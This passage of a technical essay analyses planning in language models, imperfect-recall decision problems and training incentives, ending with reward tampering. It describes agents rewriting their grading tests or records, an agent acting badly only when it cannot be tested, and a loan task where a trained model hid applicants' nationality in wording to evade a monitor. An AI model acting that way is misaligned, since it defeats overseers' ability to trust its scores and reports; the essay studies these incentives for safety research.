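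To check whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. In one 9-billion-parameter model, two attention components carried 59% to 93% of the steering effect in the examples they analysed. These components read from the end of the first line while the model wrote the second, so later positions used something an earlier position had computed.

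Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in Qwen-3 models of different sizes. They used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model was using the stored word to choose the article.

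When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen models towards a new rhyme, the final word changed to match about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' result, but the difference may arise because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the model's context and continued to steer while it chose the final word. That could hide a modest contribution from the words in between.

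Larger models also show signs of planning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, then steered the model using the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the steering result is stronger evidence of planning than the wording of the description.

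How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before a token mostly concerns the next few tokens when the text follows an artificial grammar, but concerns tokens further ahead in path-finding tasks.

A model can plan without pre-caching. Even a model optimized at each position only to predict the next word could benefit from anticipating "rabbit", since the rhyme helps determine whether "like" is a good word to write now. The forum post makes the same point about chess, where predicting the next move may require thinking several moves ahead. To show pre-caching, an experiment would have to find that the representation of "rabbit" at the line break helps predict later words more than it helps predict the next one. Steering experiments show that later words depend on the representation, but don't show why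 training produced it.

### Predicting text and being rewarded for it

A model that prepares for later tokens might be expected to choose tokens that make the rest of the text easier to predict. Training on existing text gives it no reason to do so. In a comment on the forum post, Oesterheld explains the difference with a model in three parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into an internal summary y. The second, g₁, uses y to predict a token z₁, and the third, g₂, uses y and z₁ to predict the next token, z₂:

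y = f(x), z₁ = g₁(y), z₂ = g₂(y, z₁).

Training adjusts g₁ to predict z₁, g₂ to predict z₂, and f to help with both. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the text rather than g₁'s prediction.

If f has limited capacity, the two predictions have to share it. When z₁ is easy to predict, most of the capacity can go to z₂, and training will make the prediction of z₁ slightly worse if that makes the prediction of z₂ much better. This is the same kind of compromise as in the example with θ and c, but here it affects what the network computes internally.

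Training puts no such pressure on the output of g₁. Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0 but hard to predict when z₁ is 1. If g₁ predicted z₁ = 0 more often than it occurs, the first prediction would get worse and the second would not change, because the training text determines which z₁ the third part receives.

g₁ also doesn't learn to leave messages for g₂. In another of Oesterheld's examples, z₁ and z₂ are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, and only g₁ is powerful enough to calculate them from scratch. g₁ could help by outputting 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, which puts the previous number, 34, in the decimals so that g₂ only has to add. But the true text contains 55, so g₂ would never receive the message in training, and g₁ would lose accuracy by sending it.

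Suppose a developer instead feeds g₁'s output into g₂ during training but still updates g₁ only for its own prediction. Training still does not reward g₁ for sending messages. But f now also affects z₂ through g₁'s output. Oesterheld points out that training could therefore shape f to make g₁ produce something useful to g₂, unless the developer blocks the gradient along that path.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it rewards the first output for its effect on the second. Suppose a model writes a question and then answers it. In the training text, half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The model answers every easy question correctly and half of the hard ones. Prediction training teaches it to write easy questions half the time, to match the text. If a developer then rewards each correct answer with 1, and the model writes an easy question with probability q, its expected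 reward is

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2,

which is highest when every question is easy. Since the policy gradient credits every token with the reward for the whole response, the tokens in the question get credit for the answer. For the same reason, a message like the hidden Fibonacci number would now pay off if it raised the total reward. Writing out intermediate steps before an answer is a more ordinary way for a model to pass useful results to its later tokens.

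Myopic training as Wu and colleagues define it wouldn't prevent this. It blocks the gradient that passes through hidden states, but the reward reaches the question's tokens directly, as a multiplier. To prevent it, a developer would also have to credit each token only with the reward that arrives at that token. If the whole reward came at the end of the response, only the last token would receive any credit.

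Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own output, as in reinforcement learning, may also encourage planning. When training on existing text, a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" and favours "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun. When training on its own output, it has to continue from its mistake. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in the corresponding base models. This fits the suggestion, but such training usually combines several methods, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

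Prediction becomes harder to distinguish from reward when developers train a model to predict its own text. Suppose they have the model from the earlier example write many questions and answers, then train it to imitate only those with correct answers. They keep all the easy questions but only half of the hard ones, so the share of easy questions rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the model's accuracy on each type of question stays the same, a second round raises the share to 4/5 and a third to 8/9. Each round only trains the model to predict a fixed set of texts, but the selection between rounds favours questions that the model can answer.

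## When no single change helps but a joint change does

When a network can't fully distinguish two calls, its best policy may contain choices that look wrong when considered one at a time. Conversely, a policy can pass the one-off test, because every choice is the best one given all the others, and still earn far less than it could.

### A forgotten choice that has to match

Piccione and Rubinstein give an example without absentmindedness. A decision-maker chooses left or right, forgets which, and then has to choose the same side again. In *Modeling Limited Memory*, a chapter of a 1998 book, Rubinstein presents this as picking a password and later repeating it. The payoff is 1 for repeating "left", 2 for repeating "right", and 0 for a mismatch.

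An agent built on a language model could face the same problem. Suppose that in one turn it writes a program that saves data as either XML or JSON, and the system then deletes that turn from the context. In the next turn, the agent has to write a program that reads the data, and it knows only that the saving program exists. The pair scores 1 if both programs use XML, 2 if both use JSON, and 0 if they differ.

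A policy of always using XML earns 1. Switching to JSON in either turn alone would produce a mismatch and earn 0, so the policy passes the one-off test. Always using JSON earns 2 and passes too. If a and b are the probabilities of JSON in the two turns, the expected payoff is

V = (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2ab.

The slope in a is 3b − 1, and the slope in b is 3a − 1. Both are zero at a = b = 1/3, so this policy also passes, although it earns only 2/3, less than either fixed format.

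A small change to both turns together doesn't help either. If a model that always writes XML switches to writing JSON with probability ε in each turn, its expected reward is 1 − 2ε + 3ε², which exceeds 1 only when ε is above 2/3. If training starts with the same probability of JSON in both turns, it ends at JSON only if that probability is above 1/3.

Rubinstein uses the example to criticise the assumption that a decision-maker controls only its present action. That assumption gives no way to distinguish left-left from the better right-right, which Rubinstein finds ridiculous. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the one-off test to games with several players. They defend the test, but grant in a footnote that in the password game it doesn't rule out a policy that one might consider unrealistic. The assumption holds for the agent's second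 turn, which can't change the first. Training can change both turns in one update, but it stays at XML because it follows the slope, and near always-XML the slope leads towards XML in both turns.

A decision-maker that could replan the rest of the run would do better, because in the first turn it could adopt "JSON now and JSON later" and earn 2. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under two conditions, a policy is optimal exactly when no such replanning would improve it. The problem must not involve absentmindedness, and the decision-maker must never have had different information about a chance event in two runs that later look the same to it.

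Without the second condition, replanning can also fail. In another of their examples, chance decides which of two information sets comes first. The best plan is to stop at both, but a decision-maker who plans to continue at both has no reason to change the plan when it replans, because at each set it assumes that it would have continued at the other. Rubinstein calls this a "bad equilibrium" in the decision-maker's mind.

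### A gain that only two changes can produce

Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the gain from a joint change begins immediately but is too small for the slope to show. A player chooses L, C or R. After L, the same choice comes up once more, and the player can't tell the two visits apart. A different information set offers X or Y. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and everything else pays 0. The expected payoff is therefore

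V = 5 · P(L) · P(R) · P(X) + P(R) · P(Y).

Suppose the policy always chooses C at one information set and X at the other, which earns 0. This policy passes the one-off test because no single switch earns more. Switching once to L leads to a second visit, where the player chooses C again and earns 0. Switching once to R leads to X, which also earns 0. Switching from X to Y doesn't help after the player has chosen C.

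If the player shifts a probability of ε from C, half to L and half to R, the payoff becomes 5 × (ε/2)² = 5ε²/4. This is 0.0125 for ε = 0.1 and 0.000125 for ε = 0.01. The gain is proportional to the square of the shift, so the slope at always-C is zero. At ε = 1, L and R each have a probability of 1/2 and the payoff is 5/4, the most any policy can earn.

Another policy, R with Y, has an expected payoff of 1 and also passes the evidential test with path beliefs, which allows a change at every visit to one information set. X is better than Y only if L has a probability above 1/5, and this policy never chooses L. Mixing in L helps only if the player also chooses X. To do better, the player has to make large changes at both information sets. If the player moves in equal steps from this policy to the best one, the expected payoff first falls from 1 to about 0.79 before rising to 1.25.

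| Policy | Expected payoff | Can a one-off change help? | Can changing one whole information set help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, with X | 0 | No | Yes |
| R, with Y | 1 | No | No |
| L and R equally, with X | 5/4 | No | No |

The two bad policies would affect training differently. R with Y is a local optimum, so small updates from nearby policies lead back to it. Always-C is only a flat spot, and a policy close to it improves by moving away. But a learner that samples its own runs may rarely get a reward to learn from. If the player chooses L and R 1% of the time each, and always X, only one run in 10,000 gets any reward. About 90% of batches of 1,000 runs then contain no reward and produce no update.

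Tewolde and colleagues also consider a version in which a fair coin picks X or Y. A single switch from C to R is then worth 1/2, so always-C fails the test. The only policy that passes chooses R with probability 0.6 and L with probability 0.4. (The paper has the two letters the wrong way round.)

### Working backwards with full recall

With perfect recall, checking single changes is enough if one checks them in the right order. For a language model with full context and a length limit, one works backward, first choosing the best token at every prefix with only one token remaining, then at every prefix one token shorter, given the choices already made, and so on. When the procedure reaches an early token, the later choices are already optimal for every token it could pick, so it evaluates each single change together with the best continuation.

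If the system kept the first turn in the XML and JSON example, the procedure would begin with the reading program. The best choice there is XML if the saving program uses XML, worth 1, and JSON if it uses JSON, worth 2. The procedure would then go back to the saving program and choose JSON, because 2 is more than 1.

The check has to include prefixes that the policy never reaches. Suppose the agent can now see its first turn, but its policy is to save as XML and then write an XML reader whatever format the first program used. Saving as JSON would then earn 0, so the agent keeps to XML. Its bad response to JSON never lowers its reward, because it never saves as JSON.

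Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that restoring a player's memory can even create such a policy. In their example, the only policy that passes the tests without memory is the best one, which has a payoff of 1. With perfect recall, another policy also passes, and its payoff can be arbitrarily close to zero. They address this by considering policies that give every action a small positive probability, and by measuring the gain from a change as if the player had already reached the information set. With perfect recall, only optimal policies pass this stricter test. But if the player recovers only part of its memory, a bad policy can pass where none did before.

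Language models that sample at temperature 1 do give every token some probability, but training doesn't measure gains in this way. It gives little weight to rarely visited prefixes, as the slope identity implies. Suppose the agent with full recall saves as JSON 1% of the time, and then writes a JSON reader 1% of the time. After saving as XML, it always writes an XML reader. In 10,000 runs, it saves as JSON about 100 times and fails to read the data in about 99 of them. Saving as JSON therefore looks like a mistake until the agent reads JSON correctly more than half the time.

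Training pushes the agent away from saving as JSON 49 times as strongly, in log-odds, as it pushes the agent towards reading JSON correctly. It therefore removes most of the agent's chances to learn the reading step. A developer could avoid this by starting some runs with the program that saves as JSON already written, so that the agent practises reading JSON before it has learned not to save in that format.

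### How hard the search is

Finding the best policy under imperfect recall is NP-hard, and Tewolde and colleagues show that this holds even for a tree three moves deep with a single information set. Without absentmindedness, the problem is still NP-hard with three moves and three actions per information set. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty, because it is NP-complete to distinguish problems in which some policy reaches a target payoff from those in which every policy misses it by a fixed margin.

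Finding an action-optimal policy is probably easier, but still hard at high precision. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the task is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search). Problems in this class always have a solution, and one can look for it by repeatedly improving a continuous function. "Complete" means that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of such a method. The task remains CLS-complete even without absentmindedness.

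Gradient descent is fast only for moderate precision. The number of steps grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so each extra decimal place can multiply the steps by a constant factor. A method that was fast in the CLS sense would run in time polynomial in the number of decimal places.

The completeness result requires that, for each information set, it is easy to compute a positive lower bound on the expected number of visits that holds for every policy that ever visits the set. The one-off payoff of an action is the slope divided by the expected number of visits, so when that number is tiny, any error in the slope is magnified. If a policy visits an information set once in a million runs, an error of 0.000001 in the slope becomes an error of 1 in the payoff. The driver's problem meets this condition because he always reaches the first intersection.

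None of this guarantees a good policy. Deciding whether any action-optimal policy reaches a given target payoff is again NP-hard.

### A benchmark of 61 problems

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 problems of three types. In detection problems, the player searches a graph for hidden groups and forgets every unsuccessful guess. Random problems have randomly generated trees and payoffs. In simulation problems, a developer tests an agent that can't tell a test from deployment.

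One of their simulation problems shows how a poor policy can pass the one-off test. An agent can act well or badly. In deployment, acting badly pays it 10 and acting well pays it 1. Before deployment, the developer runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second test with probability 4/5. Acting badly in a test ends the run with a payoff of 0. If the agent acts well with probability g, its expected payoff is

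V(g) = (10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

Under the paper's payoffs, an agent that always acts badly earns 2, because it escapes testing a fifth of the time. Acting well only once would lower this to 1.8, since a second test usually follows the first and the agent would fail it. But if the agent acts well about 55% of the time, it earns about 2.43. The bad policy is a weak trap, because small gradient steps lead back to it only if the probability of acting well, g, starts below about 0.02.

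Only one of the eight algorithms in the comparison, the commercial solver Gurobi, searches for the true optimum. Of the other seven, three are gradient methods and four belong to the regret matching family. Tewolde and colleagues ran each of these seven from 12 random starting points and reported the median. Most runs had a limit of four hours.

| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
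|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive regret matching+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and regret matching+ took 7. On a random problem with 18 million nodes, gradient descent took about two and a half hours and regret matching+ took 24 minutes. The researchers reported the best of several settings for each gradient method, which gave those methods an advantage because regret matching has no settings to tune.

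Poor stopping points were less of a problem than the theory allows. On the simulation problems, all seven methods reached the same payoffs. Payoffs differed more on the random problems. On one with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00, while gradient descent stopped at 0.95 and regret matching at 0.92. On another with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi reached 0.69, gradient descent 0.55 and regret matching+ 0.65.

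Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which these methods do very badly. One has the payoff

f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)²/ε,

where x is the probability of an action. With ε = 0.1, the payoff is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. But it falls at first as x rises from 0, and for k = 20 it keeps falling until x reaches about 0.89. A method that starts at random therefore has an 89% chance of ending at 0.1. In another problem, with payoff 16x²(1 − x)², regret matching overshoots the best policy at x = 1/2 and gets stuck at a payoff of 0, while gradient descent can reach 1 if it starts close enough. A third problem has the reverse outcome.

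All of these methods calculated exact slopes by going through the whole tree. Language-model training estimates slopes from sampled runs and can't set each probability separately, so the benchmark may understate how often such training stops at poor points. The paper leaves larger problems, and the use of modern reinforcement learning on them, to future work.

### What memory is worth

A policy can also earn little because the player has forgotten something important. Berker and colleagues measure this loss by the value of recall, the best payoff with perfect recall divided by the best payoff without it. In one example, a player earns at most 2/3 without memory and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall is (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4. The player could earn 2 if it also learned the result of a chance event it never saw, but the measure excludes this gain because perfect recall restores only what the player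 once knew or did.

For the driver, the value of recall is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. Berker and colleagues base their upper limit for problems without chance events on the probability that an absentminded player could follow the best path. At each information set that the path visits more than once, the player can randomize over actions in the proportions in which the path uses them. To get home, the driver must continue once and exit once, so he would choose each action with probability 1/2 and succeed with probability 1/4. The value of recall can't exceed the inverse of this probability, which is 4.

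Imperfect recall can severely limit what a player can achieve. Suppose a player has to choose L five times and then R five times, with a memory wipe after every choice. The payoff is 1 for the exact sequence and 0 for anything else. A player with memory can always succeed, but the best policy without memory is to choose L or R with equal probability each time, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

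Chance events can make memory valuable even without absentmindedness. Suppose a tool gives an agent one of n equally likely codes, and the agent has to enter the code twice. If the system clears the tool's output after the first entry, the agent's best chance of success is 1/n, so the value of recall is n. Berker and colleagues prove that, without absentmindedness, a single chance event with n outcomes can't make the value of recall larger than n. When a problem has both chance events and absentmindedness, multiplying their two limits gives an upper limit on the value of recall.

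If a problem has neither, the value of recall is exactly 1. The agent that forgets its file format is in this position, because always using JSON earns 2 with or without the deleted turn. So its memory loss doesn't explain why always using XML earns only 1.

Berker and colleagues also bound how bad a policy that passes the evidential test can be. Suppose we adopt some fixed policy at one information set at a time, keeping the current policy elsewhere. If the average payoff from doing this is always at least λ times the best payoff minus μ times the current one, then every policy that passes the test earns at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best payoff. In the file-format example, always-JSON satisfies this condition with λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, which guarantees a quarter of the best payoff of 2, or 0.5. The worst policy that passes earns 2/3.

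### Teams whose members share one policy

Tewolde and colleagues connect action-optimal policies with a result from the 2022 paper "For learning in symmetric teams, local optima are global Nash equilibria", by Emmons, Oesterheld and others. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their own behaviour alone.

When interchangeable team members each make one decision, share a payoff and use the same probabilities, no member can gain by switching actions alone if their shared policy is a local optimum. If one could gain, so could any other, and a tiny shift by all of them toward that action would raise the payoff, so the policy would not be a local optimum. The same reasoning applies to the driver's best plan, with visits in place of members.

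"Global" in the title means that no change by one member helps, however large, but the team may still have a better policy available. If two programmers choose file formats independently, with the same payoffs as before, both choosing XML is a local optimum and a Nash equilibrium, although both choosing JSON would earn twice as much.

The guarantee is weaker for repeated visits. At a local optimum, no one-off deviation can help, but a change at every visit still can. Suppose a program asks a model for a file format twice with identical input, and matching answers earn the same payoffs as before. Always answering XML is a local optimum and passes the one-off test, but switching to JSON at both calls would double the payoff. Even this weaker guarantee requires that training can adjust the shared probabilities freely. In the earlier example where the call number only weakly affected the output,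 the best available policy failed the one-off test at both calls.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in which members of the team start to behave differently. Take a model that has learned to continue with probability 2/3 in the two-call example, and suppose the program begins to label the calls A and B in random order. If the model continues with probability p on A and q on B, its expected payoff is

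2(p + q) − 3pq.

At p = q = 2/3, the expected payoff is still 4/3, and its slopes in p and q are both zero, so changing either probability alone doesn't help. But raising p by δ and lowering q by δ adds 3δ², and always continuing on A and stopping on B earns 2. Unlike with always-XML, training wouldn't stay at this starting point for long if the weights can adjust the two probabilities separately. Sampling noise will make p and q slightly different, and the gradient will then widen the gap.

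## Whether an incentive belongs to a token, a turn, an episode or the weights

If two changes raise a model's reward only when made together, whether the model has an incentive to make them depends on what we count as one decision. This matters when a model could raise its reward by interfering with its own scoring, since that often takes several steps. An analyst may find an incentive when examining the whole policy but none when examining the steps one at a time.

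### Influence diagrams

Researchers often study incentives with causal influence diagrams. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses three types of node. Square decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, diamond utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and round chance nodes for everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node marks information available at that decision, and the agent's choice can depend only on such information.

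*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. If the posts stayed the same but the user had the opinions that some other posts would have produced, the expected number of clicks might change. If so, influencing opinions is a means to getting clicks, and the program has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive. The paper also uses an older concept, value of information, which a variable has if the decision-maker could earn more by observing it before choosing.

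An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can influence that variable. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a related concept, value of control, requires only that the agent would benefit from being able to set the variable.

The arrows show where influence is possible, but not how strong it is. If no path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to clicks, the program can't have an incentive to change those opinions. If there is such a path, whether the program has that incentive depends on how strong the influences are. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that a diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

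### Reward tampering

Reward tampering means raising the recorded reward by interfering with how it is produced. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from exploiting a badly designed score without interfering with the scoring process. An agent can tamper with the reward function, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that score it, or with the information the function receives, as when the agent feeds those tests false output.

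In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans at every step by the reward function in force at that step. Its behavior then depends on what it assumes about its later actions. If it expects them to follow whatever reward function is in force at the time, it has a reason to protect the current one, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The absent-minded driver's choice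 at an intersection depends on the same kind of assumption.

### Four places to put the decision

*CPGD* (2025) describes two common ways to model language-model training. In one, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. In the other, the whole response is a single action. For agents that use tools, it is also natural to treat each turn as an action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a diagram of this kind, in which a step ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way the policy could take into account.

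An analyst can also draw one node for the policy, with an arrow to every action. *Agent Incentives* notes that a single decision node can represent the choice of a policy for a process with many steps. Or the analyst can treat one step as the decision and fix the policy for the later steps, which gives a token node or a turn node.

| Node | The decision | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One token at one position | The text so far and the policy for later tokens |
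| Turn | Everything the model writes before the next outside response | Earlier turns and the policy for later turns |
| Episode | The complete sequence of actions in one run | Behaviour in other runs |
| Policy | The probabilities of all actions on all inputs | The environment, the reward and the information available at each step |

### Opening and altering a grading record

Suppose an agent takes two steps and receives the same input at both, as in the two-call example. At each step it can work (W), open its grading record (A) or alter the record (B), and altering has no effect unless the record is already open. Two W's give a payoff of 1, and A followed by B gives 5. One W combined with one A or B gives 0.5, because only half the work gets done. Every other sequence gives 0. These payoffs are invented for illustration.

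If a model always works, replacing just one W with A or B lowers the reward from 1 to 0.5, so the model has no incentive to tamper at any token node. The same is true at the turn nodes, because the context reset puts each step in its own turn.

Now let the policy change at both steps. Let s be the total probability of A and B, split equally between them. The model works twice with probability (1 − s)², works exactly once with probability 2s(1 − s), and opens and then alters the record with probability (s/2)². The planning value is

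V(s) = (1 − s)² + 0.5 × 2s(1 − s) + 5 × (s/2)² = 1 − s + 1.25s².

At s = 1 the model never works and earns 1.25 on average, the most any policy can earn here. A policy node therefore shows an incentive to tamper.

Treating the whole episode as one decision node exaggerates this incentive. The best choice would then be A followed by B, for a payoff of 5, but no policy can reliably produce that sequence from two identical inputs.

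| Node | Best alternative to always working | Expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One A or B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Turn | One A or B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Episode | A, then B | 5 | +4 |
| Policy | A and B equally likely at both steps | 1.25 | +0.25 |

The token and policy nodes give consistent incentives for very small changes because, by the slope identity, the policy's incentive is then the visit-weighted sum of the one-off incentives. Each step has a one-off incentive of −0.5 and the model visits the input twice, so the slope of V at s = 0 is 2 × (−0.5) = −1. A larger change also alters both steps in some runs. In this example, those runs contribute the 1.25s² term, which adds an incentive that neither token has by itself.

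The incentive at a single token can change with the rest of the policy. When the model already tampers at every step, choosing A or B at just one step is worth 1.25 on average and choosing W there is worth 0.5, so there is an incentive at each token to keep tampering.

### Which policy training would reach

The slope of V is 2.5s − 1, which is zero at s = 0.4. If A and B start out equally likely, gradient ascent returns to honest work from any s below 0.4 and moves to full tampering from any s above it. At s = 0.4, the model earns only 0.8, and tampering doesn't beat honest work until s exceeds 0.8.

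If A and B aren't equally likely, shifting probability from W to A helps only when the model chooses B with probability above 1/5. The same is true with A and B swapped.

A model that starts well below the threshold may never encounter the high reward. At s = 0.01, A comes before B in only 1 run in 40,000. More generally, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) says that standard training methods such as GRPO and PPO make no progress if the starting model almost never produces the rewarded behaviour. Researchers can set that starting probability by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does to move models towards or away from a target behaviour. A similar design could test for a threshold like 0.4 in a real model.

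Real schemes may be easier to learn, because one step can earn a little reward before the other has adapted. Farquhar and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a two-step loan task. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

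Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply.

They also tested the trained model's rewritten applications with a separate decision-maker that training had not changed. Early in training, the scheme needed little coordination between the two steps, but the model later found a better scheme that required coordination. This suggests a way around a barrier like the one at 0.4, since a one-off incentive can establish the first half of a scheme and the second half can then adapt to it.

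### Drawing the rule as well as the action

An ordinary influence diagram doesn't show whether two decisions follow the same rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised causal graphs, which give each variable a second node for the mechanism that determines it. For a decision, that mechanism is the decision rule.

Their example is a mouse on an icy grid. The mouse can go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse can learn about this over repeated trials, the mouse changes its rule. If the experimenter moves the cheese only after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse still goes right. For a language model, the corresponding difference is between changing the reward before training and changing it once the weights are fixed.

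Fox and colleagues draw the absent-minded driver and absent-minded Bob the same way, with one rule node feeding both decisions, and they define absentmindedness by this shared rule. Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the same possible observations. A player with perfect recall always observes more at the later decision, so the two decisions can't share a rule in this sense. The same is true of two steps of a language model with full context. A player whose fixed policy depends only on the current state of a repeated process counts as absentminded, because the same rule applies at every time step.

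An analyst can then ask what happens if the action changes or if the rule changes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this difference to classify decision theories. In standard causal decision theory, the analyst changes the action and takes the agent's observations into account. In "updateless" theories, which recommend acting as one would have committed to act in advance, the analyst changes the rule and disregards what the agent has since observed.

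MacDermott and colleagues also describe how to measure the two effects by randomly assigning either actions or decision rules to many similar agents. With a language model, assigning actions means overwriting single answers in a run, as token nodes require, and assigning decision rules means running the task with different weights, as the policy node requires.

A change to the rule can mean changing one copy of it or changing every copy. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players run identical source code. One can imagine changing the compiled program for one player only, or changing how that code compiles everywhere. Similarly, if the two calls of the grading example ran on separate servers, one could alter the weights on one server or alter the file that both servers load. Only the second change makes both calls behave alike. MacDermott and colleagues conclude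 that agents with different decision theories face different incentives, and they propose combining their graphs with incentive analysis.

### Giving the memory back

Suppose the system keeps the first step in the context. After A, choosing B yields 5, choosing W yields 0.5 and choosing A again yields 0. After W, the best choice is W, which yields 1. Opening the record at the first step is therefore worth 5, and working is worth 1. The incentive to tamper now appears at the first token, provided the analyst has already worked out the best choice at the second.

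This works only if the input at step 2 shows what the model did at step 1. If the input includes the step number but not the earlier action, the plan "A at step 1, B at step 2" still gives a reward of 5. But if the model starts from always working, changing its action at only one step lowers the reward to 0.5. Backward reasoning can't start from either step, because B is a good choice at step 2 only if the model opens the record at step 1.

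| What the model can tell at the second step | Best tampering policy | Expected payoff | Does working backwards find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about position or the first action | A and B equally likely | 1.25 | No |
| The step number | A, then B | 5 | No |
| The step number and the first action | A, then B | 5 | Yes |

A condition called sufficient recall explains the difference between the last two rows. Fox and colleagues draw an arrow from one rule to another if the first can affect which choice is best for the second. A player has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules never form a loop. When the model can see its first action, the best response to A is B, however often the first rule chooses A. The only arrow then runs from the second rule to the first, so an analyst can begin at the second step. When the model sees only the step number, the best choice for each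 rule depends on the other rule, so the arrows form a loop. When the inputs are identical, there is only one rule, and the definition doesn't apply because it assumes that each rule governs a single decision.

Sufficient recall is a weaker requirement than perfect recall. A model could lose a search result and still have sufficient recall if that result no longer affects its reward. Fox and colleagues show that an algorithm can check for sufficient recall in polynomial time.

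The value of seeing the first action depends on how much other information the model has. Suppose the model has the step number and its first action is A or B with equal probability. Without seeing that action, its best second action is B, for an average payoff of 2.5. If it can see the first action, it chooses B after A and W after B, for an average of 2.75. Seeing the first action therefore adds only 0.25, whereas adding the step number raised the best attainable payoff from 1.25 to 5.

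Memory also lowers the barrier in training. Suppose the model opens the record with probability a at the first step and then alters it with probability β, and otherwise works. The planning value is

V = 1 + a(4.5β − 0.5).

Opening the record raises expected reward once β exceeds 1/9. Altering an open record raises it at any β, so training increases β as long as the model sometimes opens the record. Training may still eliminate A before the model has learned to follow it with B. If the inputs are identical, the model also can't distinguish steps where the record is open from steps where it isn't and altering lowers expected reward.

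### What trimming the context prevents

In this example, removing the first step and the step number from the context lowers the maximum expected reward for tampering from 5 to 1.25. Honest work keeps its full reward because it uses the same action at both steps. If A followed by B earned R instead of 5, the best tampering policy would have an expected reward of R/4, so trimming the context would remove the incentive to tamper for any R below 4.

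Trimming is more effective against longer schemes. If tampering took three different actions in a fixed order, a model with identical inputs at every step would succeed at most 1 time in 27. The reward for successful tampering would then have to be more than 27 times the reward for honest work. But the same limit applies to useful tasks that require different actions in a fixed order.

All this assumes that the trimmed context is the same at both steps. An open grading record may appear in the next tool result, or the model may leave a note in a file. In a diagram, either adds a path from the first action to the second decision. The loan task shows how hard it is to close such paths. The original application was gone by the second step, but the rewritten text remained, and its tone still revealed the applicant's nationality. Nationality had value of information at the second step, which created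 an incentive at the first step to pass it on.

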